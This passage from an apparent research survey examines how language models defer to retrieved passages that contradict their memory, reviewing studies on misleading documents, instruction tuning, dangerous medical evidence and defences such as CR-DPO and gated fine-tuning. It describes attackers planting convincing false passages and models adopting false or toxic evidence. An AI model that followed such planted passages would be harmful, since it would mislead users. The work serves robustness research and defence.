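The earlier results could still be right, and the change has at least three possible causes. One is a difference between the models. Llama 4 Maverick's lower rate on famous subjects shows that models still differ on identical sentences, and several 2025 papers still found that Llama-3-8B tended to keep its memorized answers when the context contradicted them. But GPT-4o followed fewer than half of ConFiQA's false passages, so a capable commercial model can still show this tendency on a different test. Running old and new models on the same passages would separate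 the effect of the model from that of the test, but none of these studies does so.

The form of the passage may also matter. A single sentence has no surrounding details to clash with the new name, unlike the passage with the "Amritsar White Sox". *Three Regimes* attributes much of the disagreement between older studies to this difference but doesn't test that explanation, since all its conflicts have the same form. The best evidence that plausibility matters is Sun and colleagues' test of GPT-5.2, in which plausible contradictions misled the model far more often than implausible ones when it had to answer from memory.

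The type of question matters too. The models in *Three Regimes* answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly closed-book, so on many questions they had no correct answer to override. Not knowing the answer seems to explain little of GPT-5.5's behaviour, because under the "You said" prompt it followed the sentence equally often whether or not it had known the answer. But Llama 4 Maverick followed it 83.0% of the time when its closed-book answer was wrong and 56.6% when it was right.

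There is still room for improvement with smaller open models, implausible documents and questions that require reasoning. The older methods transferred worst to reasoning questions.

### Copying a name or reading the passage

A model can score nearly 100% on single-sentence conflicts by copying the new name. Entity substitution has the same weakness, especially when the passage contains only one name of the right type. Asking other questions after the same false sentence can separate copying from reading. Suppose the context is "The capital of France is London":

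| Question | A model that copies the new name | A model that reads and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | London | London |
| Which river runs through the capital of France? | London | The Thames |
| What is the capital of Italy? | London | Rome, or "I don't know" if it must use only the passage |

Only the last two questions distinguish the models. Minder and colleagues' arithmetic task and Yamin and colleagues' question about the language of Paris resemble the river question because their answers aren't in the context. KAFT's irrelevant passages and the premise about New York resemble the question about Italy. Chained questions such as ConFiQA's are a weaker test because the passage usually contains the answer and the model only has to choose the right name. The memorization ratio can't distinguish the two skills on any of these tests because it ignores answers that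 match neither source.

In Sun and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B could find the relevant sentence in many cases where it didn't answer from it. When the model had to copy the sentence that answered the question, a plausible contradiction lowered its score only from 75.1 to 71.4, and an implausible one raised it to 80.4. When it had to choose an answer using only the passage, its accuracy fell from 78.8% to 47.2% with a plausible contradiction and to 42.6% with an implausible one. The scores aren't directly comparable between tasks because the copying task used a different scoring method and didn't offer multiple-choice answers.

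## Does more deference make a model easier to mislead?

In one sense, more deference necessarily makes a model easier to mislead, because some of the passages a deferential model follows are false. KAFT builds this in by treating a passage as relevant whenever it entails an answer, whether or not that answer is true. Researchers disagree about whether the model itself should guard against false passages. They can measure how much accuracy a more deferential model gains from good passages and loses from bad ones.

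### Who should check the passage?

On one view, a model should report what a document says, and checking sources is the retrieval system's job. Whoever runs that system chooses which collections it searches, and can favour some publishers and remove pages that are old or turn out to be wrong. The model often has much less information. In the London example, it sees one sentence with no author, date or website. This arrangement also makes errors easier to trace. If a model repeats a false document, a developer can find the document and fix it. If the model silently replaces the document's claim with its own, as in some of the summaries that Zahraei and colleagues collected, the user may never learn what the document claimed. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) warn in *FaithEval* that inaccurate or ungrounded answers can erode users' trust, especially in healthcare, finance and law.

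This view relies on retrieval systems to supply accurate text, but they search for text that is relevant to a question, and a relevant page can be wrong.

The opposing view focuses on the person who asked the question, who may read only the answer. A model that repeats a false passage fails that person, whichever component let the passage in, and it does more harm if it would have answered correctly closed-book. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, compare the model to a healthcare provider, who would question improbable evidence. They don't claim that models should always question such evidence, and say it is unclear where to draw the line. Improbable passages can also be true. If a model trained before Elon Musk took over Twitter rejected everything at odds with its training data, it would have rejected the news that he was running the company.

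The two views are easier to reconcile when the model can answer in a full sentence. For example, "The passage names London, but the capital of France is Paris" reports the passage's claim and corrects it. Some tests, including Bi, Huang and colleagues' benchmark, give no credit for such a reply, and a model can give it only if it detects the error.

### The trade-off in numbers

A simple calculation with invented figures shows when deference pays. Suppose a model follows the passage at rate d and otherwise gives its closed-book answer. Passages are right with probability p, and closed-book answers with probability k. If the model's choice of source has nothing to do with which source is right, then

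accuracy ≈ d × p + (1 − d) × k

With k = 0.6, the results are:

| Share of passages that are right | Accuracy at d = 0.7 | Accuracy at d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 84.5% | 95% |
| 50% | 53% | 50% |

Increasing deference, d, changes accuracy by the size of the increase times (p − k), where p is how often the passages are right and k is how often the model's memory is right. More deference therefore improves accuracy whenever p is greater than k.

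A model can become more accurate even as it becomes easier to mislead. In the top row, the fully deferential model repeats 5 false passages per 100 questions, compared with 3.5 for the other model, but it makes only 5 errors in total, compared with 15.5. A test that used only false passages would show the harm but miss the large improvement on a realistic mixture.

The formula goes wrong on questions that the model knows well, where its memory is much more accurate than average. GPT-4o, for example, answered 96.3% of the school science questions in Ming and colleagues' benchmark correctly without a passage, so full deference would improve its accuracy on those questions only if more than 96.3% of the passages were right. Models also tend to keep the answers they know best; Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, followed a false sentence less often when the subject was famous. So, contrary to the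 formula's assumption, the model's choice of source is related to which source is right.

An extreme case shows how much this matters. Suppose the model knows 60 of 100 answers and none of the others, so k is still 0.6. It follows the passage on half of the questions it knows and on all of the rest, so d is still 0.7. Full deference then changes its behavior only on questions it already knows. If half of the passages are right, full deference lowers its accuracy from 65% to 50%, a loss of 15 points instead of 3. If 95% are right, full deference lowers its accuracy slightly, from 96.5% to 95%, where the formula predicted a gain of more than 10 points.

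Planted documents break the assumption in a more harmful way. Someone who wants a model to give a false answer can choose the question and write a convincing passage. The model is then more likely to follow this passage than an ordinary false one, and p may be close to zero for that question, no matter how reliable the collection is on average.

### Fine-tuning on helpful documents

To find out whether training for deference makes a model easier to mislead, researchers need to test the same model before and after the training, and count it as an error when the model repeats the answer from a false passage. *Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026), also titled *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, comes closest to such a test.

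The researchers fine-tuned five Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents, each a single sentence written by one of Google's Gemini models. None, four or all of the eight came from the question's subject and supported the right answer, and the rest came from another subject. This varied the amount of useful information while keeping the amount of text about the same. None of the training documents was misleading.

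The researchers then tested the models on new questions with supporting documents, misleading documents or no documents. The misleading documents were subtler than the London sentence because they steered the model towards a wrong answer without naming it. One question was which condition is most likely to produce symptoms similar to anxiety, and the right answer is hyperthyroidism. A misleading document pointed towards Addison's disease with the remark that long-term malaise can be mistaken for an anxiety state.

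The table gives average accuracy over the four subjects, before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with eight helpful documents per question.

| Model size (parameters) | Supporting documents | No documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 60.7% → 73.8% | 23.4% → 23.2% | 15.3% → 8.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 73.9% → 79.6% | 39.7% → 37.0% | 25.0% → 17.7% |
| 4 billion | 82.2% → 87.8% | 50.0% → 49.1% | 34.6% → 22.3% |
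| 8 billion | 85.6% → 89.7% | 57.9% → 55.9% | 37.3% → 23.5% |
| 14 billion | 85.4% → 89.8% | 63.5% → 58.4% | 36.9% → 28.5% |

The training made every model more accurate with supporting documents and less accurate with misleading ones. In the three larger models, the loss was about two to three times the gain. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 4.1 points with supporting documents and lost 13.8 with misleading ones. If every question came with one kind of document or the other, more than about 77% would need supporting documents for the training to raise this model's overall accuracy. For the smallest model, which had much more to gain from reading, the threshold is about a third.

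Fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the loss, because accuracy against misleading documents rose in all five models when the researchers trained them on the same questions with eight irrelevant documents or with none. In the largest model, it rose from 36.9% to about 43% with either kind of training, but fell to 28.5% after training with helpful documents. The models seem to have become harder to mislead when they had to answer the training questions without help, though in most cases they also became less accurate with supporting documents.

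Results differed a great deal by subject. With misleading documents, the largest model's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 4.4% in law and from 57.2% to 47.4% in economics.

Training on helpful documents instead of irrelevant ones widened the gap between accuracy with supporting documents and accuracy with misleading ones by 18 to 43 points, a statistically significant change at every model size. It had a smaller effect on questions without documents, lowering accuracy by 1.7 to 6.3 points, and that decline was not significant for the 8-billion-parameter model.

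Uzunoglu and colleagues' explanation is that a model can reduce its training error either by storing information in its weights or by reading it in the context, and helpful documents make reading easier. They prove that the minimum amount of task information a model must store to reach a given error rate never rises as the context gets longer, because the model can always ignore the extra text and do what it did before. This shows that a model could store less, but not that training will produce such a model.

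In more informative experiments on the three smaller models, they updated only the attention parts or only the feed-forward layers, which probably store factual knowledge. Updating only attention gave accuracy 2 to 9 points higher with supporting documents but 6 to 12 points lower with misleading ones. A developer may therefore be able to influence the trade-off by choosing which parts to train, but neither choice avoided it.

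This is a before-and-after comparison, but the training differed from the methods in earlier sections. It used neither counterfactual passages, which KAFT uses, nor rejected answers, which Context-DPO uses. It most closely resembles ordinary fine-tuning with passages, such as Lee and colleagues' experiment. The results also include only the share of right answers, so some of the additional errors may be answers that the documents didn't favour.

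### Instruction tuning and misinformation

In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) compared four openly available instruction-tuned models with their base versions. They used 1,464 multiple-choice questions from a dataset whose questions GPT-4 could easily answer without supporting text. Each question came with a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer. For example, the first state in the United States was Delaware, but the paragraph for that question argues for Virginia on the grounds that English colonists founded Jamestown there in 1607.

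Their measure is the misinformation susceptibility rate:

susceptibility = questions answered correctly closed-book but answered as the misinformation suggests when it is present ÷ all questions answered correctly closed-book

This measure counts the passage's answer as an error, unlike most of the measures so far. It also leaves out questions the model couldn't answer without the passage. If a model knows 80 answers and switches to the passage's false answer on 60 of them, the rate is 75%.

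The researchers put the paragraph in the same user message as the question, in a separate user message, or in a message that appears to come from the assistant. The table shows the rates on questions from Natural Questions, first for the base version and then for the instruction-tuned one.

| Model | Same message as the question | Separate user message | Assistant's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 46.9% → 67.1% | 52.3% → 77.3% | 66.4% → 47.0% |
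| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% → 88.2% | 52.7% → 92.4% | 65.9% → 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3% → 79.2% | 68.6% → 84.6% | 78.7% → 86.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% → 54.6% | 54.6% → 84.3% | 62.4% → 82.9% |

Han and colleagues emphasize that susceptibility to misinformation shifts from the assistant's message to the user's. All the base models were most susceptible to misinformation in the assistant's message, and after instruction tuning three of the four were most susceptible to it in a separate user message. On these questions, however, only Llama-3 became less susceptible to misinformation from the assistant as it became more susceptible to misinformation from the user. The other three models became more susceptible wherever the misinformation appeared. Across all three sources of questions, susceptibility to misinformation in a separate user message rose by 11 to 40 points.

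Part of this increase may be obedience, since instruction tuning is supposed to make models follow instructions. The prompt told the models to choose the correct answer "based on the document", so a model that picks Virginia has arguably done what it was asked. Han and colleagues also tried a version that told the models to use their own knowledge if the document appeared to be wrong. On Natural Questions, this cut GPT-4o's average rate by about 69% of its original value and GPT-4o mini's by about 20%, but it hardly changed the four open models. This suggests that GPT-4o could recognize many of the false paragraphs and followed them because of the prompt. The open models either didn't recognize them or didn't act on the warning.

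The comparison has other gaps. Base models have no chat template, so the researchers labelled the speakers by hand. Each version's rate also covers only the questions it could answer closed-book, and those questions may differ between versions. The models' makers don't disclose the details of their instruction tuning, so outsiders can't tell which part of it caused the change.

The result is compatible with Goyal and colleagues' finding that deference rises and then falls during instruction tuning. Han and colleagues compare models only before and after tuning, and in Goyal and colleagues' conflict tests Llama-2 also ended slightly more deferential than it began.

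Neither experiment tests training designed to increase deference. Instruction tuning has many purposes, and higher susceptibility to misinformation is a side effect.

### Models that accept dangerous medical evidence

Mo and colleagues asked what existing models do when false evidence is also dangerous. They started with 203 questions from systematic reviews, which combine the results of several clinical trials. Each question asks whether some outcome is higher, lower or the same with a treatment than with a comparison, and comes with reports of the trials. The researchers replaced the treatment's name, in both the question and the reports, with a substitute of one of four kinds:

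- an invented word, such as "blirbex"
- a different real treatment, such as penicillin
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a toxic or illegal substance, such as mustard gas or heroin

The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, and allowed "uncertain" as an answer. The models chose "uncertain" more often without the trial reports. When the prompt included the altered reports, the models mostly gave the same answers as they had for the real treatment, whether the substitute was an invented word or a poison. No model refused to answer a question, although GPT-5-mini, which the researchers had also used to make the substitutions, had declined to write the altered evidence in three of the toxic cases.

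A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped only slightly. Even with that prompt, no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers rose by more than 13 percentage points when the real treatment was replaced. Larger models did no better than small ones. The models' written reasoning also contained few objections. For toxic substances, up to 80% of responses did not indicate that anything was wrong. In other cases, a model explained the problem away, for example by suggesting that "SIM card" might mean some flat material that the body could absorb.

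The researchers followed one substitute, "toaster", through the internal states of a Qwen model. They trained a classifier to tell everyday objects from treatments. After about six mentions in the altered reports, the classifier labeled the toaster a treatment. Putting the word into random sentences from other trials didn't have the same effect.

The invented words make these models harder to judge. A report about "blirbex" looks just like a report about a new drug, and a model that refused to accept it would be useless for summarizing recent research. If the models are at fault, it is for treating mustard gas in much the same way. The question also asks for a conclusion "given these studies", so an answer of "higher" may accurately describe what the reports claim. It doesn't show that the model would advise anyone to take heroin, though a careful human reviewer would surely have mentioned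 the heroin.

In one follow-up experiment, Mo and colleagues had a separate model flag implausible or dangerous evidence and added its warnings to the prompt. With the warnings, two smaller models identified the problem more often and their uncertainty rose slightly, but they still tended to accept the evidence. This weakens the case for leaving checking to the retrieval system, which would do better to remove a bad document it detects than to pass it on with a warning.

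This study shows that released models are easily misled, but it doesn't show that deference training made them so. Its one relevant comparison is between HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model trained in reasoning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the general model it derives from. The researchers concluded from individual cases that the reasoning training improved the use of evidence but also increased reliance on the context, especially when the treatment was an everyday object. This is suggestive, but it involves only one pair of models, and the training was meant to improve reasoning rather than change deference.

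Accepting false input is also hard to fault when the task is only to restate it. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models turn true and false structured facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into ordinary text in four languages. Texts based on the false facts scored only 0.05 points lower for faithfulness on a five-point scale. The researchers had expected a larger difference, and they found that a poorly chosen judge model would have exaggerated the gap. Someone converting a database into prose would want this behaviour, because the model should not change the entries.

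### How benchmarks take sides

A study may count credulity as a success or a failure, depending on its scoring. For FaithEval's counterfactual task, Ming and colleagues took about 1,000 multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren and had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer, such as that wood is magnetic. The benchmark counts that wrong answer as correct.

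GPT-4o scored 47.5% on this task, compared with 96.3% on the same questions without a passage. Ming and colleagues call this a significant gap in faithfulness, since people could find the expected answer in the passage about 95% of the time. A researcher who wanted models to resist misinformation could see the same score as moderately good news, because in more than half of the cases GPT-4o did not adopt the false claim. Situated faithfulness would count each adopted claim as an error. Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models rely too heavily on false passages.

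The benchmark's scoring is defensible because its prompt tells the model to use only the information in the context, which makes "wood is magnetic" the right reply. But the score becomes a problem when developers treat it as a general measure of quality. Si and colleagues' CANOE training raised Llama-3-8B's score on this task by about 23 points, so the trained model repeated false science more often when told to rely on the passage. If it also does this without that instruction, the gain also measures how much easier the model has become to mislead. Running the same test without the instruction, and marking the false answers wrong, would show whether it does.

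People on both sides of the dispute could accept the answers that FaithEval's other two tasks call for. In one, the passage lacks the answer and the model should reply "unknown". In the other, two documents disagree and the model should reply "conflict". But training or prompting a model to be suspicious has a drawback here too. When Ming and colleagues added the instruction about conflicting documents to prompts whose documents were consistent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

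The choice of training data can also hide what a model has learned about trusting passages. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* tested what happens when training passages that contain an answer come from one dataset and passages without an answer come from another. Some of the models answered almost everything or abstained almost every time, depending on which dataset a test question resembled. They had apparently learned to recognize the source instead of checking whether the passage was sufficient. Training on matched pairs, with both kinds of passage for the same question, gave better results in most cases. A model that relies on recognizing the source could look cautious on a benchmark and still accept a false passage written in the style of the dataset it had learned to answer from.

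## Can a model learn to defer only to passages that deserve it?

A model that followed true passages and rejected false ones would avoid the trade-off in the last section. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang and colleagues used prompts, rules and training to try to move existing models towards this goal, called situated faithfulness. Other researchers have trained models to resist bad passages in different ways. Each method needs a signal that separates bad passages from good ones, and in several cases that signal has little to do with the passage itself.

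### Scoring the choice between two sources

Huang and colleagues' score, SF, averages a model's accuracy with true passages and with false ones:

SF = (A_true + A_false) / 2

A_true can reach 100%. A_false should not exceed the model's closed-book accuracy, k, because a false passage can't supply a right answer that the model lacks. The highest possible score is therefore (100% + k)/2. Suppose a model can answer 80 of 100 questions closed-book:

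| Model's habit | True passages | False passages | SF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the passage | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Ignores every passage | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always picks the right source | 100% | 80% | 90% |

A model that ignores every passage scores its closed-book accuracy, k, which here is 30 points higher than the score of a perfectly context-faithful model. A model that chose at random between the passage and its own memory would score between the two. A method therefore has to beat closed-book accuracy, not just plain prompting, to show that the model can tell when to trust a passage.

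In practice, a model can slightly exceed the ceiling. On one dataset, GPT-4o mini answered 20.0% of questions correctly closed-book but 25.3% when given a false passage and a warning about it. The false passage may have contained useful hints, or the different prompt may have led the model to a different answer.

### Real mistakes from Reddit

Five of the six test sets come from existing question-answering datasets. Most of their false passages are true passages that a language model has altered. The sixth, RedditQA, uses mistakes that people made themselves. Software found Reddit posts containing factual claims, and GPT-4o picked out the doubtful ones and wrote a multiple-choice question about each. Human annotators then checked that the post was wrong, that it led to a wrong answer and that an authoritative source supported the right one. In one post about asylum policy, the writer claims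 that Australia permanently resettles 80,000 refugees a year. The annotators put the usual annual figure for 2010 to 2020 at 10,000 to 20,000. The finished set has 226 questions.

With a plain prompt, the models followed these posts readily. GPT-4o answered 84.1% of the RedditQA test questions correctly closed-book but only 12.5% when given the false post. Llama-3-8B fell from 76.7% to 9.7%. Both scores with the post were below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

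Some of this may be the model following its prompt. In Han and colleagues' misinformation tests, the plain prompt instructed the model to use the information in the document, and all three of its demonstrations contained reliable documents.

### Prompts and rules that compare the sources

The simplest remedy is to warn the model in the prompt that the document may not be trustworthy and ask it to judge the document's reliability before answering. The prompt also places the question before the passage. In a pilot with false passages, this order raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 46.0% to 78.8% on RedditQA and from 33.3% to 48.0% on TriviaQA. The prompt doesn't indicate which passages are false, so the model must rely on its own judgement.

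A longer method makes the comparison explicit. The model first gives a closed-book answer and a separate answer from the passage. It then writes out how it arrived at the closed-book answer, checks the passage against the facts it has recalled, and chooses based on whether it can recall other facts that support its closed-book answer. In one demonstration, the passage gives London as the capital of France. The model recalls that Paris has been the capital since the tenth century and that the National Assembly sits there, so it keeps Paris. In another, the closed-book answer is that Paul Caillaud was a football player. The model can't name a team he played for, and the passage gives details of his career as a pharmacist and politician, so it switches to the passage's answer.

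Huang and colleagues also tried fixed rules. The most successful keeps the model's closed-book answer if the model assigns it a probability above a threshold, such as 0.5, and otherwise takes the answer from the passage. A similar rule based on the model's confidence in the passage's answer worked much less well. A model can be nearly certain of an answer it reads in a passage, whether or not the passage is correct. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o mini's confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well when it answered closed-book (82.1 on a scale where chance is 50), but hardly at all when it answered from the passage (52.4).

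The table averages the six datasets. CR-DPO is a training method that Huang and colleagues applied only to Llama.

| Method | GPT-4o mini: true / false passages | SF | Llama-3-8B: true / false passages | SF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 59% / 59% | 59.0 | 47% / 47% | 47.4 |
| Plain prompt | 93% / 10% | 51.7 | 92% / 10% | 51.0 |
| Warning | 92% / 46% | 68.9 | 86% / 25% | 55.7 |
| Explicit comparison | 87% / 52% | 69.5 | 80% / 27% | 53.5 |
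| Confidence rule | 81% / 52% | 66.9 | 74% / 43% | 58.7 |
| CR-DPO | not tested | not tested | 82% / 42% | 62.4 |

With GPT-4o mini, the explicit comparison scored 17.8 points higher than plain prompting. GPT-4o scored 53.9 with plain prompting (93% with true passages and 15% with false ones) and gained up to 24.2 points with the same family of methods. The order reversed for Llama, where the confidence rule beat both prompts.

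The gains are smaller when measured against closed-book accuracy. GPT-4o scored 70.8 without any passages, and its best method added about 7 points. GPT-4o mini's best method added 10.5 points to its own closed-book score. On TriviaQA, which is easy for GPT-4o, the confidence rule scored 90.5, slightly below the 90.7 for closed-book answering.

The SF score also gives true and false passages equal weight, but few search systems would return them in equal numbers. By the last section's arithmetic, the warning would make GPT-4o mini more accurate overall than the plain prompt if at least about 5% of passages were false. The explicit comparison reduces accuracy on true passages more, so its threshold is about 13%. The warning looks like the better default for a collection with fairly few false passages, even though its SF score is slightly lower.

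### Why the rules don't travel well

A confidence rule needs a threshold, and the best threshold varies by dataset. When Huang and colleagues tuned the threshold for Llama on FreshQA, which includes questions about facts that change, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 84.0% with true passages but fell from 23.7% to 18.0% with false ones.

Better-calibrated confidence doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a model is right on half the questions and reports 50% confidence on every one. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

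The researchers also fine-tuned Llama to judge whether its own closed-book answers were correct. Its judgements improved on datasets like those it was trained on. On RedditQA, which contributed only noisy training data, the share of its correct answers that it judged correct fell from 85% to 13%. It then followed nearly every post, and its SF score dropped from 75.6 to 51.7. On ClashEval, the same tendency to judge its own answers wrong raised the score from 35.0 to 50.0, because Llama could answer few of those questions correctly without the passage and did better by following it. A score can therefore rise because the model has changed which source it follows by default, rather than because its judgement has improved.

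### CR-DPO: preferences between chains of reasoning

Llama often recalled the right facts but still chose the wrong answer. When asked which city had Richard Daley as mayor for 21 years, it correctly stated that he led Chicago from 1955 to 1976. But the false passage described his achievements in Philadelphia in detail, and Llama chose Philadelphia.

Huang and colleagues' Confidence Reasoning Direct Preference Optimization, or CR-DPO, trains the model on pairs of written arguments. It uses the DPO loss described earlier, with an added term that keeps the preferred argument probable. The model writes both arguments itself:

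1. If its closed-book answer is wrong, it receives a true passage. The researchers tell it that the passage is right and ask it to explain why, which gives the preferred argument.
2. They then tell it, falsely, that its own answer is right. The resulting defence is the rejected argument.
3. If its closed-book answer is right, it receives a false passage, and the preferred argument defends the closed-book answer.

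Unlike in Context-DPO, the preferred source changes from one question to the next. After training, Llama answered "Chicago".

Training raised average accuracy by 8.9 points over the untrained explicit comparison, from 53.5% to 62.4%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 82% with true passages and from 27% to 42% with false ones. The gain was 10.4 points on the four kinds of question used in training and 5.9 on the other two. The confidence rule reached 60.6%, less than 2 points below the trained model, but its threshold was tuned separately for each test dataset using sample questions from that dataset.

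The written reasoning seems important. Models trained to prefer answers without reasoning scored 7.5 points lower on average and 19 points lower on FreshQA. Models trained to imitate the good arguments, without the rejected ones, scored 5.5 points lower. Arguments written by GPT-4o also worked slightly worse on most datasets than Llama's own, probably because they trained Llama to cite facts it hadn't learned. Li and colleagues had used each model's own closed-book answers in KAFT for a similar reason.

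CR-DPO also remained effective when the researchers changed the style of the false text on RedditQA. The trained model scored between 72% and 77% whether the error appeared in the original post, a single sentence, an anecdote, ten restatements or an encyclopedia-style article with invented citations. The untrained comparison model scored between 35% and 49%, with its lowest score on the encyclopedia style.

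However, in the training pairs, the passage is false whenever the model's closed-book answer is right and true whenever that answer is wrong. A model could therefore get every pair right using only its confidence in its own answer, without assessing the passage's reliability. The tests on false text in different styles can't rule this out, because style wouldn't affect such a model either.

### A gate inside the network

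Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Context-Robust LLMs*, look for the signal in the model's internal state. Earlier work had found that this state differs when a passage contradicts the model's knowledge or doesn't help with the question. Their method, gated representation fine-tuning, leaves the weights alone and adds a small correction to the list of numbers, h, at one layer:

h_new = h + g × Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh), where g = σ(w·h + c)

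The gate, g, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the correction to apply. W and R compress the long list to four numbers, and Rᵀ expands the result back to full length. Training adjusts only about 37,000 numbers in a model with 6.74 billion.

The researchers asked Llama-2-7B-Chat each question three times without a passage. They called a question known if all three answers were right and unknown if all three were wrong, and left out the rest. Training on 100 questions of each kind taught the gate and the reply together:

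| Question | Passage | Gate target | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Helpful | 0 | The passage's answer |
| Known | Agrees | 0 | The shared answer |
| Known | Contradicts | 1 | Both answers, marked as contradictory |
| Known | Unhelpful | 1 | The closed-book answer, with a note that the passage didn't help |

If a passage says that Sacramento is the capital of Harding County, the model should report the contradiction, then give its own answer, California, and then the passage's answer. In an optional second step, software reruns the question on the original model without the passage and inserts that answer into the reply.

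| Test of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Original | With the gate | With the second query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, short false passage | 34.6% | 60.9% | 82.5% |
| Known, long false passage | 25.3% | 61.2% | 88.2% |
| Known, related but unhelpful passage | 44.6% | 68.9% | 98.5% |
| Known, agreeing passage | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Unknown, short true passage | 97.3% | 98.2% | 97.3% |

The gate matters most for the last two rows. Without it, the correction applied to every passage, and accuracy on unknown questions with a short true passage fell to 89.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples barely improved resistance to false passages. The gated method also helped on a different dataset of false statements, where accuracy rose from 42.2% to 62.5%, or to 75.8% with the second query.

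These scores aren't comparable with Huang and colleagues', because a reply that gives both answers contains the true one, whereas CR-DPO has to choose. The tests also omit questions that the model gets right only some of the time, which are probably the hardest for the gate. Nor do they pair false passages with questions the model can't answer. In training, those questions always came with a helpful passage, so the model learned to accept whatever it read when it had no answer of its own.

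### Training on a true passage beside a fabricated one

Lee, Lin and Tan (2025) use a more direct method in *Finetune-RAG*. Each of their 1,653 examples contains an extract from a real document, a fictitious counterpart written by GPT-4o, a question, and an answer based only on the real extract. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to produce that answer with both extracts in the prompt.

Accuracy rose from 77.0% to 98.2%, so the reported improvement of 21.2% is in percentage points. With about 165 test questions, that is roughly 35 more correct replies. Ratings for helpfulness and depth also rose. Separating the extracts with tags didn't help, and the model trained that way reached 97.0%.

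Nothing in the prompt marks the fabricated extract. The instructions even forbid the model to use its own knowledge, which would be the obvious way to choose between extracts that give Paris and London as the capital of France. The prompt does include each extract's filename, and Lee and colleagues hope that the model will learn to notice clues such as dates or a similarly named company. But it may have learned only to recognize text written by GPT-4o, which fabricated the bad extracts for both training and testing. Having GPT-4o rewrite the true extracts as well would remove much of that clue. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the synthetic text may differ from real retrieval errors.

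The scoring is also narrow, because GPT-4o, the judge, marks a reply as accurate if it adds no details beyond the real extract, even if it answers only part of the question. Every prompt contains one real extract, so the experiment doesn't test what the model does when all the evidence is false.

### When good and bad passages compete

A search usually returns more than two passages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, model how a mixture of twenty affects the answer. They borrow the Rescorla–Wagner equation, which describes how animals learn to associate several stimuli with an outcome:

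ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − Vᵢ − γ Σ Vⱼ)

For an animal, Vᵢ is the strength of the association with stimulus i, and the sum covers the other stimuli. The salience of the stimulus is αᵢ, β is the speed of learning, λ is the maximum total strength and γ sets how strongly the stimuli compete. For a language model, Vᵢ becomes the probability that the answer draws on information of type i. These probabilities add up to about 1, and λ is set to 1, so the equation reduces to

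ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(1 − γ)(1 − Vᵢ)

The paper divides by 1 − γ instead of multiplying by it, which appears to be a mistake, but this doesn't change the shape of the curve because the paper treats γ as constant. If the constants multiply to 0.2, one more bad passage raises the influence of bad information by 19 percentage points when it is at 5%, but by only 10 when it is at 50%. The first bad passage should therefore do the most damage.

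The tests roughly fit this prediction. One fake news item among twenty accurate ones lowered GPT-4o's response quality by 23%. The next table shows a small Qwen2 model's scores as the share of bad content grows. With filtering, the model labels each passage and software removes those labeled bad.

| Share of bad content | Untrained | Filtering | RW-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.1 | 74.9 | 77.6 |
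| 5% | 61.9 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| 25% | 59.3 | 58.4 | 75.8 |
| 50% | 55.2 | 61.2 | 75.5 |
| 95% | 47.8 | 55.5 | 76.2 |

RW-Steering trains the model to judge each passage in writing before it answers, using labels that mark every passage as appropriate or not. Extra examples with up to three bad passages teach it to handle cases where it fails to spot one. Training on answers alone worked about as well when the share of bad content matched the training data, but did much worse when the share changed.

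The paper's best model improved by 39.8%, apparently in relative terms. Qwen2's average over all the mixtures rose by about 20 points, or 36%. The scores average two GPT-4o ratings, one for how closely the answer matches a reference and one for how free it is of bad content, so they are not accuracy figures. Human raters who checked a sample found a smaller benefit. For Google's Gemma-2-2b, the automatic score for freedom from bad content rose by 30 points, from 55.3 to 85.5, while the human score rose by 10, from 70.0 to 80.0.

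The label "inappropriate" covers hate speech and private data as well as fake news and false facts. Each category comes from its own existing dataset, so a model could learn to recognize the style of those datasets without checking any claims. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their data doesn't capture the full complexity of the web.

### What if the model's confident answer is out of date?

The main objection to Huang and colleagues' approach is that a model's confidence in its closed-book answer comes from training and doesn't account for later events. In the Twitter example, a model may be so sure of Jack Dorsey that it rejects the passage naming Elon Musk. The explicit comparison could make this worse, because the facts the model recalls to support Dorsey come from the same outdated data.

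A model's confidence in a remembered answer leaves out the chance that the fact has changed since training, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the model is 98% likely to have been right about a fact when its training ended, and the chance that the fact has changed since is s. The remembered answer is now right with probability 0.98 × (1 − s). For a capital city, s is close to zero, so the probability stays at about 98%. For a chief executive, s might be 30% after a couple of years, which gives 69%. If 90% of passages are right and their errors are unrelated to the model's, the model should reject the London passage and accept the one about Musk, although it was equally sure of both remembered answers.

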